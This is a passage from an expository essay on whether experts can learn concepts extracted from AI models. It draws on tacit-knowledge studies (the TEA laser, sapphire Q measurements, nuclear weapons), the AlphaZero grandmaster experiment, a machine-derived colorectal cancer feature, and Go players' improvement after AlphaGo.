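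Knowledge from models could also reduce the burden. If one concept explains ten separate facts, the next generation can learn the concept and skip some of the facts. But the current generation has to learn it on top of everything else, and most of them are already behind with their reading. Alper and colleagues (2004) estimated that keeping up with the literature relevant to primary care would take far more effort than any doctor could manage. For example, if a field publishes 200 relevant papers a week and each takes 15 minutes to read and judge, keeping up takes 50 hours a week, not counting time spent with patients.

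Doctors cope by relying on others to select and summarise papers, and most papers don't require them to learn anything difficult. The time to learn new concepts from a model would have to come out of the same overfull week. An expert who can spare two hours a week needs ten weeks to learn a concept that takes 20 hours, even though those hours would fit into half a week of full-time work.

### When an expert meets one new concept

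A radiologist who wants to learn one of the 397 features that Holland and colleagues' software described can already read a scan, so she doesn't need another 10,000 hours of practice. If the description points to something she can see but has never paid attention to, the chick-sexing result is the best guide, and it suggests she could start recognising the feature within minutes.

She would need practice to use it reliably on new patients. The students needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, and a straight-line estimate suggests they would need about 26 to reach 95%. At ten minutes per scan, that would be about 70 minutes for 80% and a little over four hours for 95%. She might do better than the students because of her experience, or worse because a scan is messier than a geometry problem. Either way, a few hours or days seems a more sensible estimate than years.

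This assumes she has enough examples. If the feature appears in one scan in 1,000 and she reads 50 scans a day, she would see seven examples in 140 working days. An album would solve the problem, as with the chicks, and the extraction software could compile one by searching old scans for the feature. It could also show her whether each of her answers matched the model's. That would teach her to agree with the model, but somebody would still have to check whether the model was right.

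A concept made of unfamiliar parts would take much longer. If it depended on 200 new patterns, each requiring seven ten-minute attempts, the radiologist would need about 233 hours of practice, or 78 days at three hours a day. This calculation is crude, since patterns may reinforce or interfere with one another, and nobody has shown that the rate for school mathematics applies to experts learning something new to everyone. But it suggests why estimates of human learning speed can differ so widely. The same radiologist could learn one concept in an afternoon and need 78 days for another, depending on how many of the parts she already knows.

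## What kinds of knowledge are hard to put into words?

A radiologist can learn a new feature in an afternoon only if somebody can describe it to her. People know how to do many things that they can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. If the most valuable knowledge in AI models is also tacit, people might be unable to describe it to the radiologist even with excellent tools for looking inside the models.

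The main studies of tacit knowledge come from physics, weapons design and mathematics. The people in them learned from papers, conversation and watching each other work, not from AI models. Microscope AI requires the same kind of teaching, because the researchers who extract a concept have to pass it on to the experts who will use it.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from stating it.

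Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because somebody is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that the other person needs to hear it. A cook who writes down a recipe might forget to mention that her oven runs hot, which she could easily explain if readers knew to ask.

Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something physical, such as balancing on a bicycle, without being able to explain how. Collins thinks science could, in principle, describe it.

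Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, points out that cyclists need it too, to ride in traffic. He doesn't expect anyone to put it fully into words in the foreseeable future, though he allows that a genius might. Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence only shows people interacting, which doesn't prove that any knowledge belongs to the group. If Turner is right, each speaker may carry the rules in her own head, and there is less reason to think they can't be described.

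The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the skill. So it's hard to tell whether a skill is impossible to explain or just hasn't been explained yet. Chick sexing seemed to need a long apprenticeship until Biederman and Shiffrar described its main cue on one page.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

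In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

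He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Even then, the first attempt often failed, and they had to visit or phone again. Four of the 12 main transfers of knowledge involved somebody working at another laboratory for an extended period.

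Secrecy was part of the problem. One scientist said he told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the experts themselves often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a heavy capacitor that had to be close to the laser's top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up.

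Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The British universities mostly didn't share because they saw each other as competitors.

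Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed. This is a bad sign for microscope AI, because the person who extracts a medical concept from a model may never have read a scan. Teaching also takes up experts' time. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. If a team that extracts concepts could host 40 week-long visits a year, it would need two and a half years to teach 100 laboratories, unless the laboratories taught one another.

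Collins admits that his case suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. Papers can also improve. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to build a laser from it began by phoning the authors.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), is about measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A struck crystal rings, and Q measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

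In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Over three weeks, the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal but still reached a Q of only about 20 million. Checkhov then found from his notebooks that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another one, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, he and the Glasgow group measured a Q of over 100 million.

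The two groups had worked together for three weeks in all, spread over about a year. The Glasgow physicists had learned to:

- hang the crystal from a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate along with it
- use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire
- grease the silk with a little lard, or by running it behind an ear (only some people's skin had the right grease)
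- do most runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one
- keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted the result.

Almost all of this fits in a list, so most of it could be stated, and some of it was already in print. The Russians' book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, and contained a diagram with a very short thread, though readers could easily have mistaken the diagram for a rough sketch. Readers had no way of knowing which details mattered. The amounts were harder to write down. One physicist judged whether there was enough grease by the band it left on the crystal, and said he had a feel for it.

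The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence in the Russian results, so they kept trying after repeated failures. Collins suggests that papers should report how many attempts a measurement took, so that others can judge how long to persist. He attributes the delay only partly to tacit knowledge, because the Cold War had also kept the scientists apart and some Western universities distrusted the Russian figures. Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the results independently, using tungsten wire.

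### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. If people stopped designing them and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to partly reinvent them.

The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

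In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. When knowledge is spread across thousands of people, it may be difficult for a few of them to take it to another country.

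These comparisons are only suggestive. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years it took don't show how long a lack of skills delayed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence inconclusive, and they accept that people who took shortcuts could perhaps build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

Their interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories bear more directly on AI. The designers used programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States. Gusterson (2005) found that after nuclear testing stopped, the laboratories were trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they couldn't test, and working out how to interpret the data they had kept from tests in the 1950s and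 1960s.

### Minutes in conversation, days on paper

Even mathematics is hard to convey in writing, though a published proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. The mathematician William Thurston says in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that specialists can often explain the solution to a major problem to each other in minutes, while a talk explaining it to others in the subfield takes an hour. As a paper, the same proof fills 15 or 20 pages, and those same people need a few hours or even days to read and understand it.

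If the conversation takes five minutes and the paper takes ten hours, the conversation is 120 times faster. The speaker can draw, gesture and skip whatever the listener already knows, and the listener can interrupt. With a paper, the writer has to translate a mental picture into symbols, and the reader has to translate the symbols back into a picture. Conversation is this fast only between people who share the background. Thurston found that he could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true.

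Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than other mathematicians could learn them, and his papers assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston had thought people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject and prove theorems themselves. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought few mathematicians understood anything close to what people in the field had once known.

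Thurston worked differently when he began to study three-dimensional spaces, giving many talks and sending his notes to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring but told him their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. As he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community".

Thurston was defending himself, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes people often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work in an article criticising speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they agree that mathematicians communicate badly, but complain that he avoids their main concern, that authors should be honest about what they have proved and put full proofs on record. The times he gives are also one expert's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that a written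 description may be the slowest way to teach a concept, and that experts will learn faster if they can question somebody who understands it.

### Is a model's knowledge tacit?

There is a good case that a model's knowledge is at worst relational, and that people will be able to state it once they have good enough tools. They have already done so for the small network that learned modular addition. Researchers can read every weight and activation, run a model a million times, and change one number while holding the rest fixed to see how the answer changes. The Glasgow physicists couldn't repeat a run with exactly the same amount of grease, and they had to wait for Checkhov to visit. Many of the obstacles in Collins's studies arose because experts kept secrets, were busy or didn't know what to mention, and none of this prevents researchers from examining a file.

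However, a complete record isn't an explanation. Collins uses the word "string" for anything with an order that somebody could interpret, including almost any physical object, and says that "strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful". Suppose a scanner had recorded every connection in the brain of Heimer Carlson, the veteran chick sexer. The file might contain everything he knew about chicks, but nobody could learn the job by reading it. Researchers' real advantage with a model is being able to experiment on it freely, which helps them look for an explanation, though a short one may not exist.

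Collins also says that building a machine is a way of making knowledge explicit, because nobody would build one that they couldn't use or interpret. Neural networks are an awkward case for this claim, because people use them successfully but can't interpret most of what is inside them.

The more serious worry is that some skills have no short description. Collins gives the example of using the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in ink, and on any day of the week. It can stand for any number, but it has to stand for the same number throughout an equation and can stand for a different one in the next. Anyone who keeps adding such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, which is no guide to new uses. Today's language models weaken this argument a little, since they use *x* correctly in new problems and their weights are a finite description of how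 to do so, though one that may be billions of numbers long.

Some rules can't be described much more briefly than by listing all their answers. Suppose a diagnosis depends on 20 signs, each present or absent. A rule has to give a yes or no for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, so listing its answers takes *N* = 1,048,576 bits. There are 2ᴺ possible rules, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the list, so fewer than one rule in 1,000 can have one. To learn almost any of these rules, a doctor would have to take in about a million bits, which would take 29 hours at 10 bits per second, and then remember them.

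But a rule that a model learns from data isn't chosen at random from all possible rules. If the model can diagnose patients with combinations of signs it never saw in training, it must have found some pattern. The pattern might be a simple points system, which needs only 20 numbers however many combinations there are.

Even a short rule can be useless to a person. A points system might give each of 1,000 signs a two-digit score. The scores would take up about 7,000 bits, or 12 minutes of reading, but no doctor could memorise them and add them up while looking at a scan. She could give the rule to a computer, but then she would be relying on its answer rather than applying the rule herself. As with somatic knowledge, a full description exists, but people can't follow it fast enough.

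The first position is therefore right that nothing in a model is hidden the way a craftsman's skill is. But for microscope AI, the length of the shortest useful explanation and whether a person can apply it matter more. Both probably vary a lot between concepts.

### What would settle it

Researchers could measure how much of a model's knowledge people can learn from a written explanation. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease correctly 90% of the time and radiologists manage 70%. Researchers study the model's internals, write one page on what it has learned, and test radiologists who have read the page on new patients. If they now score 85%, they have gained three quarters of the model's advantage (15 of 20 points). The researchers could then repeat the test with ten pages and then a hundred. If the score hardly rises, the rest of the advantage may be spread over many small regularities, or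 the radiologists may be unable to apply what they read.

To tell these apart, the researchers could write a program that follows only the written instructions. If the program scores 90% while the radiologists score 75%, the explanation is complete but too hard for people to carry out. If the program also scores 75%, the explanation leaves out most of what the model has learned.

Another group of radiologists should see only scans with the model's answers, without an explanation. They would learn from its behaviour, much as the Glasgow physicists learned by watching Checkhov. If they also reached 85%, people could acquire the skill without anyone putting it into words, though it might take them far longer than reading a page.

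A good result would show that an explanation exists, but a bad one would be harder to interpret because the researchers might have missed the explanation. Biederman missed the chick-sexing cue for almost twenty years, so one failure would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if researchers tried many concepts with steadily better tools and their explanations got no shorter.

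## What have experts been taught from inside a model, and how fast?

Researchers have run experiments close to that test with chess grandmasters and with pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. The researchers found something in a model, taught it to people and tested them on new examples. The learners mostly did well. None of the studies gives the hours they spent learning, so the best evidence on speed is the number of examples they needed.

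### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside it and found many concepts that human players already use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people don't have. Sharkey and colleagues cite this second study as a working version of microscope AI.

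"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, since these were more likely to be advanced. It compared two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, and kept the positions where they preferred different moves. That gap is small, and in a match between the two, the stronger version would score about 61% on average.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search, which tries out moves and replies. For each position, the search produces one top-rated line of play and several lower-rated ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that something in the network's activations explains the difference in rating, and tried to isolate it.

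At each step in a line of play, the network has a list of activations, *z*. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 of them. A concept vector, *v*, is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score, *v·z*, for how strongly the concept is present. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step *t*:

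minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v·z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v·z*ₜ(inferior)

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector uses only a few activations. In practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition.

Suppose a layer had three activations and the margin was 1. In one position, the preferred line gives (2, 1, 5) and the inferior line gives (2, 4, 3). The smallest vector that separates them is (0, −⅓, 0), which scores a line higher when its second number is lower. In another position, the preferred line gives (3, 2, 4) and the inferior line gives (2, 1, 2). The first vector fails here because the preferred line has the higher second number. The smallest vector that works for both positions is (0, 0, ½), which scores a line higher when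 its third number is higher. Each comparison rules out some candidate vectors, so Schut and colleagues used many, including inferior lines that branch off one or more moves into the preferred line.

Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reversed the inequality and looked for a concept that does not increase along the preferred line.

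This is a convex optimisation problem. In such problems, a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, so a computer can find it reliably. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and AlphaZero may represent others in more complicated ways.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

The method produced many vectors. Some represented concepts people already knew, and others applied only to a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another learner.

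For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which were other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions and so showed the concept in use. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that it was learning the concept and not just improving because it had a stronger teacher.

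The student improved much more when it trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played these positions as well as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The teachability stage also filtered out 97.6% of the concepts.

The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both into the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857, about 5% fewer. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games, and counted a concept as new only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. The test removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

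Of 1,000 candidate concepts, 24 would have passed the teachability test and about 17 would have passed both tests. Software did all this filtering before any grandmaster saw a puzzle.

A concept can pass both filters without being teachable to people or new to them. An earlier version of AlphaZero has the same design as the final one, so a concept it learns easily may still be hard for a person. The novelty test measures what occurs in grandmasters' games, but players may know ideas they seldom get to use. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since any new chess idea will resemble older ones such as sacrificing a piece.

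### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each player worked on three or four concepts and went through three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its analysis.
3. The player solved four new puzzles for each concept.

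A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. Schut and colleagues had no written descriptions of the concepts, and warn that their own attempts to explain them afterwards may miss something.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
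| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published table lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15 but the gain as six percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16, or 44%. The discrepancy hardly affects the total.

All four players improved, though scores rose on only eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four puzzles before the teaching and four after, a score could easily have fallen because the later puzzles were harder.

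The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, even if the changes are as similar as possible. The average gain is still about 2.7 times that minimum, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone. If we treat every puzzle as independent, a reasonable range for the overall gain is 4 to 40 percentage points.

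### Did they learn the concepts?

The experiment's main weakness is that, unlike the chick-sexing study, it had no control group. No grandmaster took both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so the second set wasn't easier by design, but a dozen puzzles per player is too few to reliably average out differences in difficulty.

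Seeing a dozen surprising solutions may also have taught the players something more general, to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level already do this. They could have tested it by showing some players solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. They made this comparison for the computer student, using random positions, but not for the players.

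One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to tell what somebody has learned. The grandmaster chose to place White's bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5. If Black chases it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3, but the pawn's move has left Black's king slightly weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

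In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger on the chess website Lichess doubts that players miss such moves because they lack a concept. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses, but they might reject the bishop move because they don't see the queen sacrifice several moves later. In that case AlphaZero is better at calculating, and a person may have little to learn.

This explains the low scores before training well, but it explains the gain less well. Looking at a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world champion calculate much better, but it might show the player which moves deserve more calculation. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, the player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

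Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internals to choose and group the puzzles, but the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's moves. Selecting the puzzles this way may have made the learning more efficient, since the players saw several examples of the same idea instead of whatever came up in AlphaZero's games. The experiment can't show how much this helped, because nobody gave the grandmasters a random selection of AlphaZero's best moves for comparison.

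### How many examples did the grandmasters need?

Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time to absorb the concepts, but don't say how much. They think more time might have produced deeper understanding. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejects them.

The grandmasters' learning rate can be roughly compared with that of the students whose practice Koedinger and colleagues analysed. The grandmasters' accuracy rose from 25% to 47%, an increase of 0.98 in log odds, after four worked puzzles per concept. That is about 0.25 per puzzle, against 0.09 per practice opportunity for the typical student. At the same rate, a grandmaster would need about six more puzzles per concept to reach 80%, or ten in all. If each took 20 minutes, that would be a little over three hours.

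This estimate is very uncertain. The grandmasters would have learned at about half the students' rate if their true gain was 4 percentage points, and at nearly five times that rate if it was 40. Even at the slow end, learning one concept would take dozens of puzzles rather than thousands. This fits the idea that an expert can learn a single concept in hours or days when it builds on what she already knows.

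### A warning sign in colon cancer

The pathologists had an easier task than the grandmasters, because they only had to recognise a feature in a picture. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which patients with colorectal cancer would die of it. They gave the model slides of tumour tissue and outcomes from 3,652 cases, without telling it what to look for.

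The model scored 0.70 and 0.69 on two further groups of patients. These scores are the probability that the model rates a patient who died of the cancer within five years as higher risk than one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model added information to what doctors already record, such as how far the tumour has spread. Those standard facts accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

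To find out what else mattered, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second model, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike. They ran 100,000 small patches of tumour images through it and used its activations to sort them into 200 groups of similar-looking patches. The amounts of these 200 kinds of tissue in each patient accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the first model's risk scores. Ten kinds alone accounted for about 60%.

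The group of patches with the highest average risk score, 2.76, showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The next highest of the 200 groups averaged 0.97. Wulczyn and colleagues called this pattern the tumour adipose feature. Software that measured only the amount of this feature in each patient scored 0.66 and 0.68 on the two sets of patients. Guessing would score 0.5, so the feature alone achieved 81% of the full model's improvement over guessing in one set and 98% in the other.

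So most of what made this model useful can, it seems, be described briefly. A doctor could get much of the benefit without the model if she could learn to recognise the sign and measure it as reliably as the software. The sign may still not account for most of what the model computes, because different signs can identify the same patients.

Wulczyn and colleagues formed the groups from the activations of the second model, which had never been trained on medical images, and used the outputs of the model that predicted survival to see which group mattered. They did not read the sign from the survival model's internals. This is a practical way to avoid the difficulty of interpreting a model directly, but it can only find signs that the second model happens to separate.

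### Teaching people to see it

Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the feature. Five people looked at 50 examples, half typical and half chosen at random from the group. They practised by deciding whether each of 50 more patches showed the feature, and received the correct answers afterwards. On a final test of 200 new patches, half of which showed the feature, two pathologists scored 87% and 90.5%. The other three scored 90%, 93% and 95.5%.

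The two pathologists did slightly worse than the other three participants, but all five were authors of the study, and the other three may have spent months looking at such patches. The differences could also be due to chance, because on a test of 200 images a person whose true accuracy is 90% will often score anywhere from 86% to 94%. Nobody took a test before the training, so the experiment shows how well these people could recognise the feature but not how much they learned from the 100 examples.

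A pathologist who can recognise a patch still has to search whole slides, decide how much of the feature is there, and reach a judgement that helps predict the patient's outcome. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy.

The two pathologists in this study had 8 and 12 years of experience with this kind of tissue. They prepared by discussing examples from the earlier study, looking at the feature at different magnifications and comparing their judgements on some old cases. Then each examined every patient's slides through an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patient's outcome. They classified the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

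They agreed on 72% of cases across the four categories, and on 90% when the question was only whether the feature was widespread. Two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance, so L'Imperio and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.69. They cite kappa values between 0.23 and 0.28 on the same kind of slide for the tumour's invasion of small vessels, a sign that pathologists have used for years.

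The pathologists' judgements also predicted survival. After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread tumour adipose feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After adjusting for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 2.85. Small amounts of the feature made no clear difference. The results were weaker for deaths from the cancer itself, partly because there were only 36.

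The Monza experiment is the more convincing of the two teaching experiments, because L'Imperio and colleagues could check the pathologists' judgements against what happened to the patients. By contrast, the grandmasters were marked right for choosing AlphaZero's move, and the people looking at patches were marked right for agreeing with the software's grouping. Because the Monza experiment looked back at old cases, it can't show that using the feature would lead to better treatment.

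### Did anyone need the model?

While Wulczyn and colleagues were getting the tumour adipose feature from software, other pathologists independently found almost the same feature by eye. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas", where tumour cells touch fat cells with none of the usual supporting tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and describes them as strikingly similar.

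The overlap makes it more likely that the sign is real. A model can pick up on quirks of one hospital's slides, and a pathologist can see a pattern that isn't there, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients from four groups, also found that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among the patients a model rated as high risk.

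It also makes the model's contribution harder to value. If pathologists would have found the sign anyway, the model only saved time or added confirmation. The chess concepts may be further from what people already know, but nobody has found a good way to describe them.

The human version is also simpler to use. According to *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review that pools earlier studies, pathologists have so far recorded only whether the contact is present or absent. L'Imperio and colleagues had to estimate how widespread their feature was, and found that the extent mattered. A future scoring system might use the pathologists' definition but also measure the amount, as with the model's feature.

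### The missing hours

These experiments tested different things, so their gains aren't directly comparable:

| What people learned | Who learned it | Teaching | Teaching time | Result | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | Four grandmasters | Four worked puzzles per concept | Fixed, but length not stated | 25% correct before, 47% after | 100% by definition |
| Tumour adipose feature in small patches | Five of the study's authors | 50 examples, then 50 practice patches with answers | Not stated | 87% to 95.5% correct after, no test before | 100% by definition |
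| Tumour adipose feature in whole cases | Two pathologists | Examples, discussion and practice on old cases | Not stated | Death rate 1.87 times as high when the feature was widespread | Not tested on these patients |

AlphaZero and the tissue-grouping software each score 100% because their own answers were counted as correct. The scores don't show that AlphaZero always finds the best move or that the software always groups tissue sensibly. The grandmasters still chose a different move from AlphaZero in more than half of the final puzzles, which is a large gap on this measure.

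People probably spent little time on the 100 teaching patches. At 30 seconds per patch, a person would have finished in 50 minutes. The pathologists in Monza may have needed longer, because they had to agree on what counted as widespread.

The available dates give only a loose upper limit on how long the Monza pathologists took to learn the tumour adipose feature. The study that introduced it appeared in April 2021, and they had finished scoring their cases by February 2022. Those ten months also included planning, collecting the slides and examining 258 patients' tumours, so the learning could have taken anything from an afternoon to several weeks.

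## How quickly did Go and chess players learn from programs that beat them?

Professional Go players began to choose better moves within about a year of getting free programs that could analyse their games. They learned by replaying the programs' moves and reading the programs' analysis, and nobody taught them anything drawn from the programs' internals.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Professional games have been recorded since long before that match, so researchers can check whether people played better after it.

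### Seventy-one years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, a program much stronger than any person. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it would have chosen, and the score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo gave its own move a 52% chance and the player's move 49%, the player's move scored 97. They scored only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested most of the learning happened there.

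Move scores hardly changed for 66 years, then climbed after 2016 and 2017. After adjusting for differences between players, the average familiar move scored 0.60 percentage points higher in the later period. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if only one player had improved, KataGo's estimate of that player's chance of winning would be roughly 18 percentage points higher by move 60 (0.60 × 30).

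Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. They scored novelty as 60 minus that move's number, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. New sequences become harder to play as the collection grows, and the first novel move had been coming later and later. After 2016 and 2017 it suddenly came earlier.

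The novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on average, and afterwards only 0.09 points lower. Perhaps the programs encouraged players to experiment, which improved their play, or perhaps players became better judges of a position and so played more new moves. Shin and colleagues don't claim to have settled which came first.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves and also found the largest gains early in the game. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess that reviews their work, move quality was stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years.

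Part of the gain came from avoiding serious mistakes. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes an earlier version of the same research, which counted a move as an error if it lowered the probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and the drop in winning probability from the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points.

A year is much longer than the hours or days an expert might need to learn one concept. A professional who studied with a program for three hours a day would spend about 1,100 hours in a year. But the players were revising their understanding of the whole opening, and nobody has counted how many separate ideas they picked up. The Go studies therefore show how fast players improved, but not how many concepts they learned per year.

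### Watching the moves or reading the analysis

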